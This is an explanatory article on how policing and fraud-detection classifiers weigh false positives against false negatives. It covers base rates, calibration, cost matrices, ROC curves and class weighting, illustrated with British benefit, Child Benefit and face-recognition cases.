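# Weighing false accusations against missed crimes: error penalties in policing and fraud-detection classifiers

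## What does it mean for a classifier to be wrong about a person?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. Police forces, benefit agencies, tax authorities and banks use classifiers to pick out people, claims or payments that may be linked to a crime. The program's output, called a flag, signals that somebody should investigate the case, stop it or treat it as high risk, but it is not a finding of guilt.

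A classifier can be wrong in two ways. It can flag an innocent person or a legitimate transaction (a false positive), or miss an offender or a fraudulent transaction (a false negative). Real classifiers make both errors, so the people who build and run them have to decide, openly or by default, how much each one matters. They may do so through the loss function (the formula that training minimizes), the cut-off for flagging a case, a quota based on how many cases investigators can handle, or the choice of what the model predicts.

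### From records to a flag

Most of these classifiers work in two steps. A model first turns a person's records into a single number, the score. For a benefit claim the records might include declared earnings, household size and earlier claims. Training adjusts the model on past cases until higher scores go, on the whole, with the cases that turned out to be fraud. The second step compares the score with a threshold. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, write the rule as

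κ(x; τ) = 1 if s(x) ≥ τ, and 0 if s(x) < τ

where x stands for the records, s(x) for the score, τ for the threshold, and 1 means a flag. An agency can change τ without touching the model, and the number of people it flags changes at once. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) accordingly describes the threshold as "a decision parameter, not a model parameter".

Police face recognition works the same way. POST, the UK Parliament's Office of Science and Technology, explains that the software reduces a face to a numerical template and compares it with stored templates. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the system ignores scores below a minimum, which is 0.6 in some live police systems.

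That 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the two faces belong to one person. A score need not be a probability, as Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) point out in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*; it only has to be higher for more likely cases. A score that works as a probability is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 30% of cases scored at 30% turn out guilty. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | s(X) = p) = p, where Y = 1 means guilty. Anyone with outcome data can test for calibration. The online chapter *Algorithmic Fairness* tests a court risk score this way. It groups defendants by score and computes the share of each group charged with another crime within two years.

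A calibrated model can still be wrong about many individuals. If 2% of all claims are fraudulent, a model that gives every claim a score of 2% is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish fraudulent claims from honest ones. If an agency flags everything scored at 30% or above, about 70 of every 100 people flagged at exactly 30% are innocent, even though the score is accurate for them as a group.

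### The four outcomes

Suppose 2% of 100,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and a model set at some threshold catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. Each claim then has one of four outcomes: a fraudulent claim is caught or missed, or an honest claim is flagged or cleared.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,600 (true positives) | 400 (false negatives) | 2,000 |
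| Honest | 4,900 (false positives) | 93,100 (true negatives) | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

The standard error measures all come from these cells. They differ mainly in what goes underneath the division line.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Guilty cases as a share of all cases | 2,000 / 100,000 = 2% |
| False positive rate | Flagged innocent cases as a share of all innocent cases | 4,900 / 98,000 = 5% |
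| False negative rate | Missed guilty cases as a share of all guilty cases | 400 / 2,000 = 20% |
| Precision | Guilty cases as a share of all flagged cases | 1,600 / 6,500 ≈ 25% |
| False discovery rate | Innocent cases as a share of all flagged cases (one minus precision) | 4,900 / 6,500 ≈ 75% |
| False positive share | Flagged innocent cases as a share of everyone, guilty and innocent together | 4,900 / 100,000 = 4.9% |

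The example is invented, but its base rate is realistic. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimated in *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) that fraud took 2.2% of benefit spending in the latest financial year. The share of claims affected can differ greatly from the share of money. On Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, the department found an overpayment in 21 of every 100 claims, counting claimants' honest mistakes and its own errors as well as fraud. The base rate is therefore much higher for a model built to find overpayments than for one built to find fraudsters.

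The table also assumes that somebody knows which claims are fraudulent, but the label involves judgement. DWP counts an overpayment as fraud in its statistics if there is evidence of fraud or merely a suspicion of fraudulent intent. Missed frauds are also hard to count. An agency that investigates only the cases it flags can calculate its precision but learns nothing about the 400 frauds it missed. To estimate those, it has to check cases whether or not they were flagged, as DWP does by having a specialist team check a sample of claims. For face recognition, *Key performance metrics* (2022), the College of Policing's guidance for British forces, tells them to put known people, such as police officers, on a special watchlist, send them past the camera and count how often the system responds.

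### Why most flagged people can be innocent

In the example only one honest claimant in twenty gets a flag, yet three out of four flagged claimants are honest. There is no contradiction. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, and 5% of a very large group comes to more than 80% of a very small one. The general formula, which is Bayes' rule applied to flags, is

precision = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

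where b is the base rate, f the false positive rate and h the hit rate, meaning one minus the false negative rate. With h at 80% and f at 5%, a base rate of 20% gives a precision of 80%. A base rate of 2% brings it down to 25%, and at 0.2% it is about 3%. The model's two error rates are the same in all three cases. For half of the flagged claimants to be guilty at a base rate of 2%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1.6%.

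A 5% false positive rate means that an honest claim has a 5% chance of being flagged. People often misread it as meaning that a flagged person is 95% likely to be guilty, a mistake statisticians call the confusion of the inverse. An official reviewing a flagged claim needs to know the chance that it is honest, which here is 75%.

Published figures can be misread in the same way. The College of Policing defines a "false alert rate" for live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. It divides the false alerts by everyone who walks past, including people on the watchlist, so it is a false positive share in the terms above. (The false positive rate is almost the same, since nearly everyone who walks past is not on the list.) According to POST, 2,067 of the London Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, a precision of 99.5%. POST put the false positive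 rate at 0.0003%, and the denominator was more than three million scanned faces, as the BBC reported in *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

A British Transport Police pilot at London stations scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to a newspaper's figures relayed by the campaign group Big Brother Watch in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That is a false alert rate of 0.0003%, the same as the Metropolitan Police's, but the Metropolitan Police's precision was 99.5% and the pilot's was zero. A single alert is far too few to judge the pilot's system by, but the comparison shows how little a rate per face scanned reveals about whether to believe an alert. The College of Policing's guidance is that the false alert rate should be 0.1% or less in most scenarios. At exactly 0.1% over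 three million faces, the Metropolitan Police would have had some 3,000 false alerts alongside its 2,067 true ones.

### Trading one error for the other

Lowering the threshold flags more people, both guilty and innocent, so false negatives fall and false positives rise. Raising it has the opposite effect. The benefit example, extended with more invented but plausible figures, illustrates this.

| Setting | Frauds caught | Honest claims flagged | Precision |
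|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, higher threshold | 1,200 (60%) | 1,960 (2%) | 38% |
| Same model, original threshold | 1,600 (80%) | 4,900 (5%) | 25% |
| Same model, lower threshold | 1,800 (90%) | 11,760 (12%) | 13% |
| Better model | 1,700 (85%) | 2,940 (3%) | 37% |

As the threshold falls, more honest claims are flagged for each extra fraud caught. Moving from the highest threshold to the original one catches 400 more frauds and flags 2,940 more honest claims, about seven for each extra fraud. The next step down catches only 200 more frauds and flags another 6,860 honest claims, about 34 for each. A lower threshold raises the hit rate, but the College of Policing warns forces that if they concentrate too much on that rate, they may get more false alerts than they can manage.

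The last row differs from the others because the better model both misses fewer frauds and flags fewer honest people than the original setting. Richer records or a better training method can sometimes achieve that. Moving the threshold never reduces both kinds of error, because the scores stay the same and fewer errors of one kind mean more of the other.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a term from signal processing, shows those trade-offs. To draw it, an analyst lowers the threshold from the highest score to the lowest and plots a point at each step, usually with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical one. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the classifier flags nobody, and ends at the top right, where it flags everybody. Scores unrelated to guilt give a straight diagonal, since any threshold then flags the same share of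 the guilty as of the innocent. A useful model's curve bows above the diagonal towards the top left corner, where the classifier would catch every offender and flag no innocent person. The first three rows of the table are points on one curve, and the fourth lies above it.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUC, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen guilty case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Howard and colleagues caution that the AUC does not show which threshold to use, and that one of two models with the same AUC may do better in the range that matters. For a fraud agency, that range is the far left of the curve, where the classifier flags few honest people.

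*Mathematics of Data Science* notes that the ROC curve can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other. Its axes show the share of innocent people flagged and the share of guilty people flagged, so the curve doesn't reflect how common guilt is. A classifier that flags 5% of the innocent and 80% of the guilty sits at the same point whether three quarters of the people it flags are innocent or one fifth. The curve also can't determine where on it an agency should operate, because that depends on how bad each error is relative to the other.

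### When an error starts to hurt

The harm a false positive does depends on how people act on the flag. Several stages usually separate the score from any lasting harm: the flag itself, an investigation, and then a sanction such as a stopped payment or an arrest. A mistake that someone corrects at the first stage may do the person no harm, but the same mistake can cost them a month's income if the sanction comes before the investigation.

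Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), has tried more than one sequence of steps after the same kind of flag. It used flight records to find people who were claiming Child Benefit but seemed to have left the country. This was a match between two databases and involved no learned score, but the outcomes fall into the same four cells. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a 2024 pilot in which experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that the claimant was still working in Britain. They dropped 12% of the matches on that basis before contacting anyone. HMRC then suspended payments to the rest and asked for proof of residence. It found that 61% of the claims under enquiry were ineligible, or 54% of all the matches, including those that staff had dropped. The payroll check therefore raised precision from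 54% to 61% between the flag and the investigation.

For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC removed the payroll check, largely because it had only temporary staff available, and extended the search from one year of travel to five. It opened 23,794 enquiries and again suspended payments at once. Some of the people affected lived in Northern Ireland and had flown out from there but come home overland through Ireland, so the flight data showed no return. The auditors estimated that 38% of the cases were ineligible, while 59% were either eligible or dropped out after HMRC brought back the payroll check. HMRC had closed about 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. Since March 2026, claimants have had a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension, so a wrongly flagged family that answers in time still has to do the paperwork but no longer loses payments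 first.

With live face recognition, an officer decides whether an alert leads to an arrest. Even true alerts often don't. The Metropolitan Police's 2,067 true alerts in 2024–25 produced 962 arrests. The force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 12 alerts on one January day in Ilford, east London. All were true, and seven ended in arrest, two in some other outcome and three in no action. None of the ten false alerts in 2024–25 led to an arrest, according to the BBC. But human review can fail. POST links retrospective face recognition, which searches police databases for a face from a photograph or video, to the wrongful arrest of a man in January 2026, although an operator is supposed to verify each match.

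The distinction between stages also matters when reading official assurances. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a member of Parliament asked how many benefit claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results. DWP replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This rules out an automatic step from score to investigation, but leaves open whether a model helps select claims for an official who then decides whether to refer them. The answer includes no error rates.

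### Accuracy is a choice of penalties

Designers who do not want to weigh these harms against each other often aim for accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right. In the benefit example, accuracy is 94.7%, because the program classifies 1,600 frauds and 93,100 honest claims correctly. A program that flagged nobody would score 98%. Compared with that program, a classifier gains one correct answer for each fraud it catches and loses one for each honest claim it flags, so it is more accurate only if more than half of the people it flags are guilty. An agency that judged its system by accuracy would therefore raise the threshold until it flagged very few people, and would miss most of the fraud.

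That might be the right policy, but it follows from measuring by accuracy, which means counting one missed fraud as exactly as bad as one wrongly flagged claimant. Flores and colleagues prove this equivalence formally. They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 research conferences, and found that accuracy was the most common measure for classifiers of this type at two of them, including one devoted to fairness and accountability. They give the example of criminal sentencing, where maximising accuracy means treating a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equal harms, which most legal systems do not accept.

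## How does the relative cost of errors set the threshold for flagging someone?

A classifier designed to maximize accuracy flags only people who are more likely guilty than innocent. If an agency thinks missing a fraud is worse than wrongly flagging a claimant, it should flag people at a lower probability of guilt. The standard calculation of the exact threshold comes from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). It can therefore be rational to act as if someone were guilty when they are probably innocent. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

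### From costs to a threshold

The calculation starts with a cost matrix, a table that assigns a cost to each of the four possible outcomes. In the simplest version, a correct decision has a cost of 0, a false positive has a cost of 1, and a false negative has a cost of r, the cost ratio.

| | Person is innocent | Person is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 1 | 0 |
| Don't flag | 0 | r |

The unit is one wrongly flagged person, so nobody has to put a sum of money on either error.

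Suppose a person has a probability p of being guilty. Flagging them is a mistake only if they are innocent, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × 1. Not flagging them is a mistake only if they are guilty, so its expected cost is p × r. Flagging costs no more than not flagging when

1 − p ≤ p × r

Adding p to both sides gives 1 ≤ p × (1 + r), so the agency should flag when

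p ≥ 1 / (1 + r)

If a missed offender counts ten times as much as a wrongly flagged person, r is 10 and the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. A claim with a 5% chance of being fraudulent has an expected penalty of 0.95 if the agency flags it and 0.5 if it doesn't, so the agency should not flag it. At 20%, the penalties are 0.8 and 2, so the agency should flag it. If the two errors count equally, r is 1 and the threshold is 50%, which maximizes accuracy. If a wrongly flagged person counts ten times as much as a missed offender, r is 1/10 and the threshold rises to 90.9%.

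The formula also gives the value of r implied by a threshold. An agency that flags people at a threshold t is acting as if r = (1 − t)/t, whether or not anyone there has thought about it. Medical researchers routinely interpret thresholds this way. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) equates a threshold of 0.1 with accepting nine false positives for each true positive. That ratio applies to cases right at the threshold. People with higher scores are more likely to be guilty, so the flagged group as a whole contains fewer innocent people per guilty one.

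### When correct decisions also have costs

In practice, correct decisions have costs too. Investigating a real fraud takes staff time, and some of the money may be gone for good. Write C_FP and C_FN for the costs of the two errors, C_TP for the cost of catching a guilty person and C_TN for the cost of leaving an innocent one alone. Perello Nieto, in the course notes *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making*, finds the threshold by setting the expected costs of the two actions equal at p = t:

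t × C_TP + (1 − t) × C_FP = t × C_FN + (1 − t) × C_TN

Collecting terms gives (1 − t) × (C_FP − C_TN) = t × (C_FN − C_TP), and therefore

t = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP − C_TN + C_FN − C_TP)

The rule is the same as before, except that r now equals (C_FN − C_TP) / (C_FP − C_TN). The numerator is the harm the agency avoids by catching a guilty person instead of missing them, and the denominator is the extra harm of flagging an innocent person instead of leaving them alone.

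Including the cost of a caught fraud can raise the threshold substantially. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missed fraud costs £3,000 and a wrong flag costs £500, counting both staff time and the harm to the claimant. If catching a fraud cost nothing, r would be 6 and the threshold 14.3%. But if £1,500 is already lost when the case is flagged and the investigation costs £200, a caught fraud costs £1,700, so catching it saves only £1,300. That lowers r to 2.6 and nearly doubles the threshold, to 27.8%.

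The lost £1,500 does not affect the decision, because the agency bears it either way. Ling and Sheng (2008) make the general point in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that adding the same amount to both entries in one column of the matrix leaves every decision unchanged. The value of r therefore depends on how much of the harm a flag can still prevent, so the size of a crime is a poor guide to it.

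Some agencies have a third choice besides flagging and clearing. Perello Nieto adds a column to the matrix for abstaining, which can mean passing the case to someone else. Suppose r is 10, and a quick look at payroll records always reveals the truth but carries 0.2 times the penalty of a wrong flag. Clearing a claim without looking makes sense only if 10p is below 0.2, meaning p is under 2%. Flagging it without looking makes sense only if 1 − p is below 0.2, meaning p is over 80%. All the claims in between should get the quick check, including many that a single threshold of 9.1% would have flagged. HMRC had a check of this kind in its Child Benefit pilot but dropped it in the full rollout. Real checks miss things, and a less reliable check is worth using on a narrower range of cases.

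### Cost matrices that make no sense

Elkan's two "reasonableness" conditions are that flagging an innocent person must cost more than leaving them alone (C_FP > C_TN) and that missing a guilty person must cost more than catching them (C_FN > C_TP). An agency can break either condition without noticing. If it counts only the money it recovers and assigns no cost to wrong flags, then C_FP equals C_TN, the threshold is zero and the lowest-cost policy is to flag everybody. If an investigation costs £200 and stops a £150 overpayment, catching the case costs more than missing it, and the lowest-cost policy is to flag nobody. In both situations, one action costs no more than the other whether or not the person is guilty, so no evidence about an individual case could change the decision.

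Elkan also insists on measuring every entry in a cost matrix from the same starting point, and criticises the matrix published with a well-known data set of German loan applicants. That matrix gives a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for the two correct decisions. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant is, so both refusals should have the same entry. If the bank has one customer of each of the four types, it gains 1 from the loan that is repaid and loses 5 on the one that isn't, for a net loss of 4. If it lends to four customers who all repay, it gains 4. The two results differ by 8, but the published matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of 6.

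This particular mistake distorts the bank's accounts but doesn't change its threshold. A coherent cost matrix would have 0 for both refusals, 5 for a default and −1 for a repaid loan. It differs from the published one only by a constant in the column for good customers, so by Ling and Sheng's rule it leads to the same decisions. Under either matrix, the bank should refuse anyone with at least a one-in-six chance of defaulting.

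Double counting, however, does change the threshold. Suppose a fraud team records a caught £3,000 fraud as a gain of £3,000 and a missed one as a loss of £3,000. The difference between catching and missing the fraud is then £6,000, although only £3,000 was at stake. If a wrong flag costs £500, the cost ratio r doubles from 6 to 12 and the threshold falls from 14.3% to 7.7%, so the team would flag many more honest people because of a bookkeeping error.

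### The same choice on the ROC curve

The cost ratio also picks out a point on the ROC curve. With h for the hit rate, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate, as before, the expected cost per case is

b × (1 − h) × r + (1 − b) × f

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show that all points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with slope

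(1 − b) / (b × r)

Parallel lines nearer the top left corner have lower costs. The best available point is where the lowest-cost line that still reaches the curve touches it. If the curve is smooth, it has the same slope as the line at that point.

In the example of 100,000 benefit claims, b is 2%, so at r = 10 the slope is 0.98 / (0.02 × 10) = 4.9. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if it catches at least 4.9 more percentage points of fraud for each extra percentage point of honest claims it flags. Moving from the higher threshold to the original one raises the hit rate by 20 points and the false positive rate by 3, a slope of 6.7, so it is worthwhile. Moving from the original to the lower threshold raises them by 10 and 7 points, a slope of only 1.4, so it is not. Adding up the errors directly gives the same answer. The error penalties below are in units of one wrongly flagged claimant.

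| Setting | Total cost at r = 1 | Total cost at r = 10 | Total cost at r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 2,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Higher threshold | 2,760 | 9,960 | 41,960 |
| Original threshold | 5,300 | 8,900 | 24,900 |
| Lower threshold | 11,960 | 13,760 | 21,760 |

The best setting is different in each column. At r = 1 the required slope is 49, which is steeper than any step between these settings, so the agency does best by flagging nobody.

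The slope depends on the base rate, but the threshold 1/(1 + r) does not, because a calibrated score already accounts for how common guilt is. A model for detecting any overpayment on Universal Credit, where the base rate is about 21%, would have a slope of 0.38 at r = 10. The probability threshold would still be 9.1%, but far more claims would exceed it.

An agency does not need to know r exactly. Of the four settings in the table, the original threshold has the lowest total cost for every ratio from about 7 to 34, so officials who disagree within that range can still agree on the setting. Provost and Fawcett give an example in which a false alarm costs between $10 and $20 and a miss between $200 and $250, so r lies between 10 and 25, and the same classifier is best across that whole range. With a wider range of slopes, three different classifiers are each best for part of it, and an agency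 has to settle the disagreement about costs before choosing one.

Uncertainty about r can also affect which model to buy. Flores and colleagues compared models that predict breast cancer risk, where doctors disagree about whether preventive treatment should start at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Those thresholds correspond to cost ratios from about 59:1 to 32:1. A model tuned to the 2% threshold had the largest average error over all possible thresholds, but the smallest over the range that doctors disagree about. Comparing models by AUC does not remove the dependence on r. Drawing on the statistician David Hand, Flores and colleagues explain that the AUC of a calibrated model is an average over many cost ratios, with weights determined by the model's own scores.

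### When staff numbers set the threshold

Many agencies let their staffing set the threshold. They have enough investigators for k cases, so they rank everyone by score and investigate the k highest. The lowest score among those cases becomes the threshold t, and the agency has implicitly treated a missed crime as (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false accusation.

Suppose a team can check 3,160 of the 100,000 claims, the number flagged at the higher threshold, and the lowest calibrated score among them is 20%. That cut-off implies a ratio of 4:1, meaning that missing a fraud is treated as four times as bad as investigating an honest claimant. If the agency hires enough people to check 6,500 claims and the lowest score is now 6%, the ratio becomes nearly 16:1. The agency's decisions now put about four times as much weight on a missed fraud, although nobody has reconsidered how bad it is to investigate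 an honest claimant. The ratio can also shift without hiring. If the number of claims doubles and the team stays the same size, the cut-off score rises and the implied ratio falls.

An implied ratio reflects what an agency does, which may differ from what its officials believe. They may think a missed fraud is as bad as 50 wrong flags but lack the staff to act on it. A quota that is too large is more troubling. Flores and colleagues point out that performance measures based on the top k cases make sense only if more than k cases deserve a flag. If officials believe the right ratio is 4:1 but have staff for 6,500 checks, they should still stop at a score of 20% and give the remaining investigators other work. Filling the quota would flag another 3,340 claims, 2,940 of them honest. Capacity should therefore limit the number of flags without replacing the cost threshold.

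Limited staffing also affects which model is best. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, observe that ordinary training gives as much weight to cases that nobody will investigate as to those near the top of the list. They instead trained models to rank the most promising cases correctly, given uncertain staffing, and report higher expected profit and precision than with ordinary classification on data from several fields.

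Wheeler's blog post *How wide to make the net in actuarial tools?* describes a police department that used a tool to score people's risk of violence. Its analysts reviewed the people with roughly the top 1,000 scores, then used other intelligence and their own judgement to choose a small number of them for a list of chronic offenders. In a sample of more than 200,000 people, 100 turned out to be violent. The top 1,000 scores included 30 of them, and the top 6,000 included 60. Should the analysts review 6,000 people instead?

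Counting a false positive as 1 and a false negative as r, the cost of each option is

top 1,000: 70 × r + 970

top 6,000: 40 × r + 5,940

The two are equal when 30 × r = 4,970, which makes r about 166. The same calculation for reviewing the top 1,000 against reviewing nobody gives a break-even ratio of about 32. Reviewing only the top 1,000 is therefore the best of the three options for any ratio between 32 and 166. The threshold formula also gives a break-even ratio of 166, because 30 of the 5,000 extra people, or 0.6%, are violent, and 1/(1 + 166) is 0.6%.

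Those break-even ratios are averages over wide bands of scores. Wheeler notes that the returns diminish down the list and are close to zero by the 6,000th person, so only a ratio far above 166 would justify the last few hundred reviews. He also treats a false positive as a small loss of an analyst's time. That is reasonable if a review has no effect on an innocent person, but the harm would be much greater if it led to a home visit or a police record.

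The benefit of a correct flag is also uncertain. Wheeler remarks that police interventions cannot be expected to prevent violence as reliably as prison does. By the general formula, if an intervention prevented only one violent act in five, preventing an act would have to be worth about 830 reviews, rather than 166, to justify flagging more people.

### What the threshold rule takes for granted

The rule compares 1/(1 + r) with a true probability, so it depends on calibrated scores. Suppose an agency chooses r = 10 and flags at 9.1%, but the model overstates the risk and only 3% of the claims it scores at 9.1% are fraudulent. At the cut-off, the agency flags 32 honest claimants for each fraud, so it is acting on a ratio of 32:1 rather than the 10:1 it chose. If the model understates the risk and 25% of those claims are fraudulent, the ratio is 3:1.

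Much larger distortions can arise when developers train a model on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims, a common response to the rarity of fraud. Elkan proves a formula for converting such a model's probabilities to a population with a different base rate. A score of 9.1% means odds of 1 to 10. If real claims include one fraud for every 49 honest claims, the true odds are 49 times lower, or 1 to 490. An agency that applied the 9.1% threshold to the raw scores would therefore be treating a missed fraud as 490 times as bad as a false flag. To treat it as 10 times as bad, the agency would have to set the threshold at 83%.

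Such errors can be fixed if the model at least ranks people in the right order. Ling and Sheng describe a method that searches past cases for the cut-off with the lowest total cost, without using the formula. Flores and colleagues cite a proof that choosing the best cut-off for a badly calibrated model amounts to recalibrating it. But the search requires past cases with known outcomes, including cases the agency did not flag, and many agencies do not have those.

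An easier check uses only the investigations an agency has already done. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that acting on a model's positive predictions beats acting on nobody only if the observed rate among the people selected exceeds the threshold. For a fraud agency, that rate is the model's precision, which must be above 9.1% if r is 10. The check can expose a harmful system, but passing it does not make the threshold right. In the benefit example, the lower threshold passes with a precision of 13%, yet it costs far more than the original one because fewer than 3% of the 7,060 claims it adds are fraudulent. An agency should therefore look at the outcomes of cases just above its cut-off as well as its overall precision.

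The rule also assumes that the thousandth wrong flag does as much harm as the first. This assumption fails when cases back up, as they did after HMRC's Child Benefit rollout, because each additional wrong flag also prolongs the wait for others. It can also fail when the same person is flagged repeatedly, since a third investigation in three years may do more damage than the first. If each wrong flag does more harm than the last, the right ratio falls as flags accumulate, and the threshold should rise.

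A single threshold is appropriate only if the costs are the same for everyone. If they vary, the threshold should too. For example, a bank can vary its threshold for flagging a payment with the amount at stake. *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (Babii, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the general formula but lets all four costs depend on the person's characteristics, and applies it to decisions about jailing defendants before trial in Broward County, Florida. The cost estimates, taken from an earlier cost-benefit study, are $126,585 for an aggravated assault, $3,906 for a theft and about $347 for a day in detention.

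In a simplified calculation, the threshold depends heavily on which crime detention would prevent. Thirty days in jail cost about $10,400, whether or not the defendant would have offended. If detention prevents an assault, which costs $126,585, the threshold is 10,400/126,585, or about 8%. If it prevents only a theft, detention costs more than the crime, and the court should never detain. The cost matrix then fails Elkan's condition that missing a guilty person must cost more than catching them.

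Babii and colleagues trained a model on cases weighted by such costs, some of which were doubled for Black defendants, and compared it with an unweighted version on 2,298 defendants. The weighted model detained 28 more people who went on to reoffend and 38 more who did not. It made 692 errors, against 682 for the unweighted model, but the total cost of errors fell from 6,680 to 5,909 in the study's units.

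## How are unequal penalties built into a model's training?

A threshold applies unequal penalties after the model has been trained. Babii and colleagues instead applied them during training, by giving some past cases more weight than others. Developers often do something similar by deleting innocent cases from the training data or copying guilty ones. With many models, the result is close to that of moving the threshold, except that a given score no longer indicates the same likelihood of guilt.

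### What a weight does to the score

Models that produce probabilities usually train on the log loss. For one past case with score q, the weighted version is

loss = −w × y × ln(q) − (1 − y) × ln(1 − q)

where y is 1 for a guilty case and 0 for an innocent one, and w is the weight on guilty cases. With w = 1 this is the ordinary log loss, and a fraud that the model scores at 10% adds 2.3 to the total. With w = 10 the same fraud adds 23. An honest claim scored at 10% adds 0.1 either way. Training makes the total over all past cases as small as possible, so a larger w pushes scores up.

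Suppose 11 claims have identical records and one of them is fraudulent. The model has to give all 11 the same score, and with w = 1 the best score is 1/11, or 9.1%. With w = 10 the single fraud counts as much as the ten honest claims together, and the best score is 50%. More generally, if a share p of the claims with some set of records is guilty, their average loss is

−w × p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

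This is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens at

q / (1 − q) = w × p / (1 − p)

The left side is the odds that the model reports and p/(1 − p) is the true odds, so the weight multiplies the odds by w. Solving for p gives a correction that turns a weighted score back into a probability:

p = q / (q + w × (1 − q))

| Reported score | True chance if w = 10 | True chance if w = 49 |
|---|---|---|
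| 10% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 29% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 47% | 16% |
| 99% | 91% | 67% |

With w = 10, more than half of the claimants marked 90% are honest, though an investigator who sees that score will probably assume that nine in ten are fraudsters. Of the claimants marked 50%, ten in eleven are honest. The investigator can't tell this from the screen unless the developers apply the correction or explain that the score is only good for ranking.

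A 50% cut-off on the weighted scores selects the same people as a cut-off of 1/(1 + w) on the true probabilities. A developer who wants a missed crime to count ten times as much as a false accusation can therefore set w to 10 and leave the cut-off at 50%, the default in most software.

Training directly on the total penalty for errors is difficult because that total changes only when a case crosses the threshold, so it can't be used to work out which way to adjust the model. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* that the weighted log loss is never smaller than a smoothed version of the total penalty, so reducing the loss lowers an upper limit on that smoothed total. For a simple linear model, the weighted log loss also has no local minima where training could get stuck short of the best solution.

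### Deleting innocent cases

Giving a fraud ten times the weight is much like having ten copies of it, or like having a tenth as many honest claims. Elkan proves the exact rule. To make a model that cuts its scores at t₀ behave like one that cuts true probabilities at t, multiply the number of innocent training cases by

[t / (1 − t)] × [(1 − t₀) / t₀]

If t₀ is 50%, the second factor is 1 and the first is 1/r, so keeping one in every r innocent cases has the same effect as a cost ratio of r. In the example of 100,000 benefit claims, a ratio of 10 means training on all 2,000 frauds and a random 9,800 of the 98,000 honest claims. The selection must be random, or at least unrelated to what the claims look like, or the model will learn from an unrepresentative set of honest claims.

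Training on equal numbers of each class, or using a "balanced" setting that weights each class by its rarity, also sets a penalty ratio. Balancing the benefit data means keeping one honest claim in 49, so a 50% cut-off then makes a missed fraud count 49 times as much as a false flag. This is equivalent to flagging every claim whose probability of fraud in the original data is above 2%, the base rate. With any data, balanced training and a 50% cut-off together flag everybody whose risk is above average. On a widely used set of card payments with one fraud for every 577 legitimate transactions, the implied penalty ratio is 577.

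### Charging for the same error twice

Weights and thresholds are two ways to express one cost ratio, and a team that uses both can apply it twice. Suppose the data scientists train with w = 10 because managers said that a missed fraud is ten times as bad as a false flag. The operations staff, who heard the same instruction, look up the threshold for 10:1 and set it at 9.1%. Putting q = 1/11 into the correction gives

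p = (1/11) / (1/11 + 10 × 10/11) = 1/101

The true threshold is just under 1%, and the effective ratio is 100:1. Since 2% of all claims are fraudulent, the agency would flag some people who are less likely than the average claimant to have committed fraud.

A model with weight w and cut-off t applies a penalty ratio of w × (1 − t)/t. A team can keep its weights and get its chosen ratio, r, by setting the cut-off at w/(w + r), which is 50% when w and r are both 10.

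Ling and Sheng's search for the cut-off with the lowest total penalty on past cases also avoids the mistake, because it works with whatever scores the model produces. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide to a popular machine-learning library, runs such a search on the German loan data with a penalty ratio of 5:1. At the default cut-off, the model's errors on 250 test applicants add up to a penalty of 232 units. The search chose a cut-off of 2%, which reduced the penalty to 134. Elkan's formula gives 1/6, or about 17% (a comment in the guide mistakenly says 1/5), so the model's scores were evidently far from true probabilities. The search needs cases that the model did not train on. When the guide repeats it on the training data, it picks 28%, which the guide attributes to overfitting.

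### When weights improve the model

Dmochowski and colleagues prove that when a model is flexible enough to fit the true probabilities and has unlimited data, weighting multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. This never changes who ranks above whom, so in that case there is no reason to prefer weighting to a threshold. The developer can train once without weights and move the threshold whenever the penalties change.

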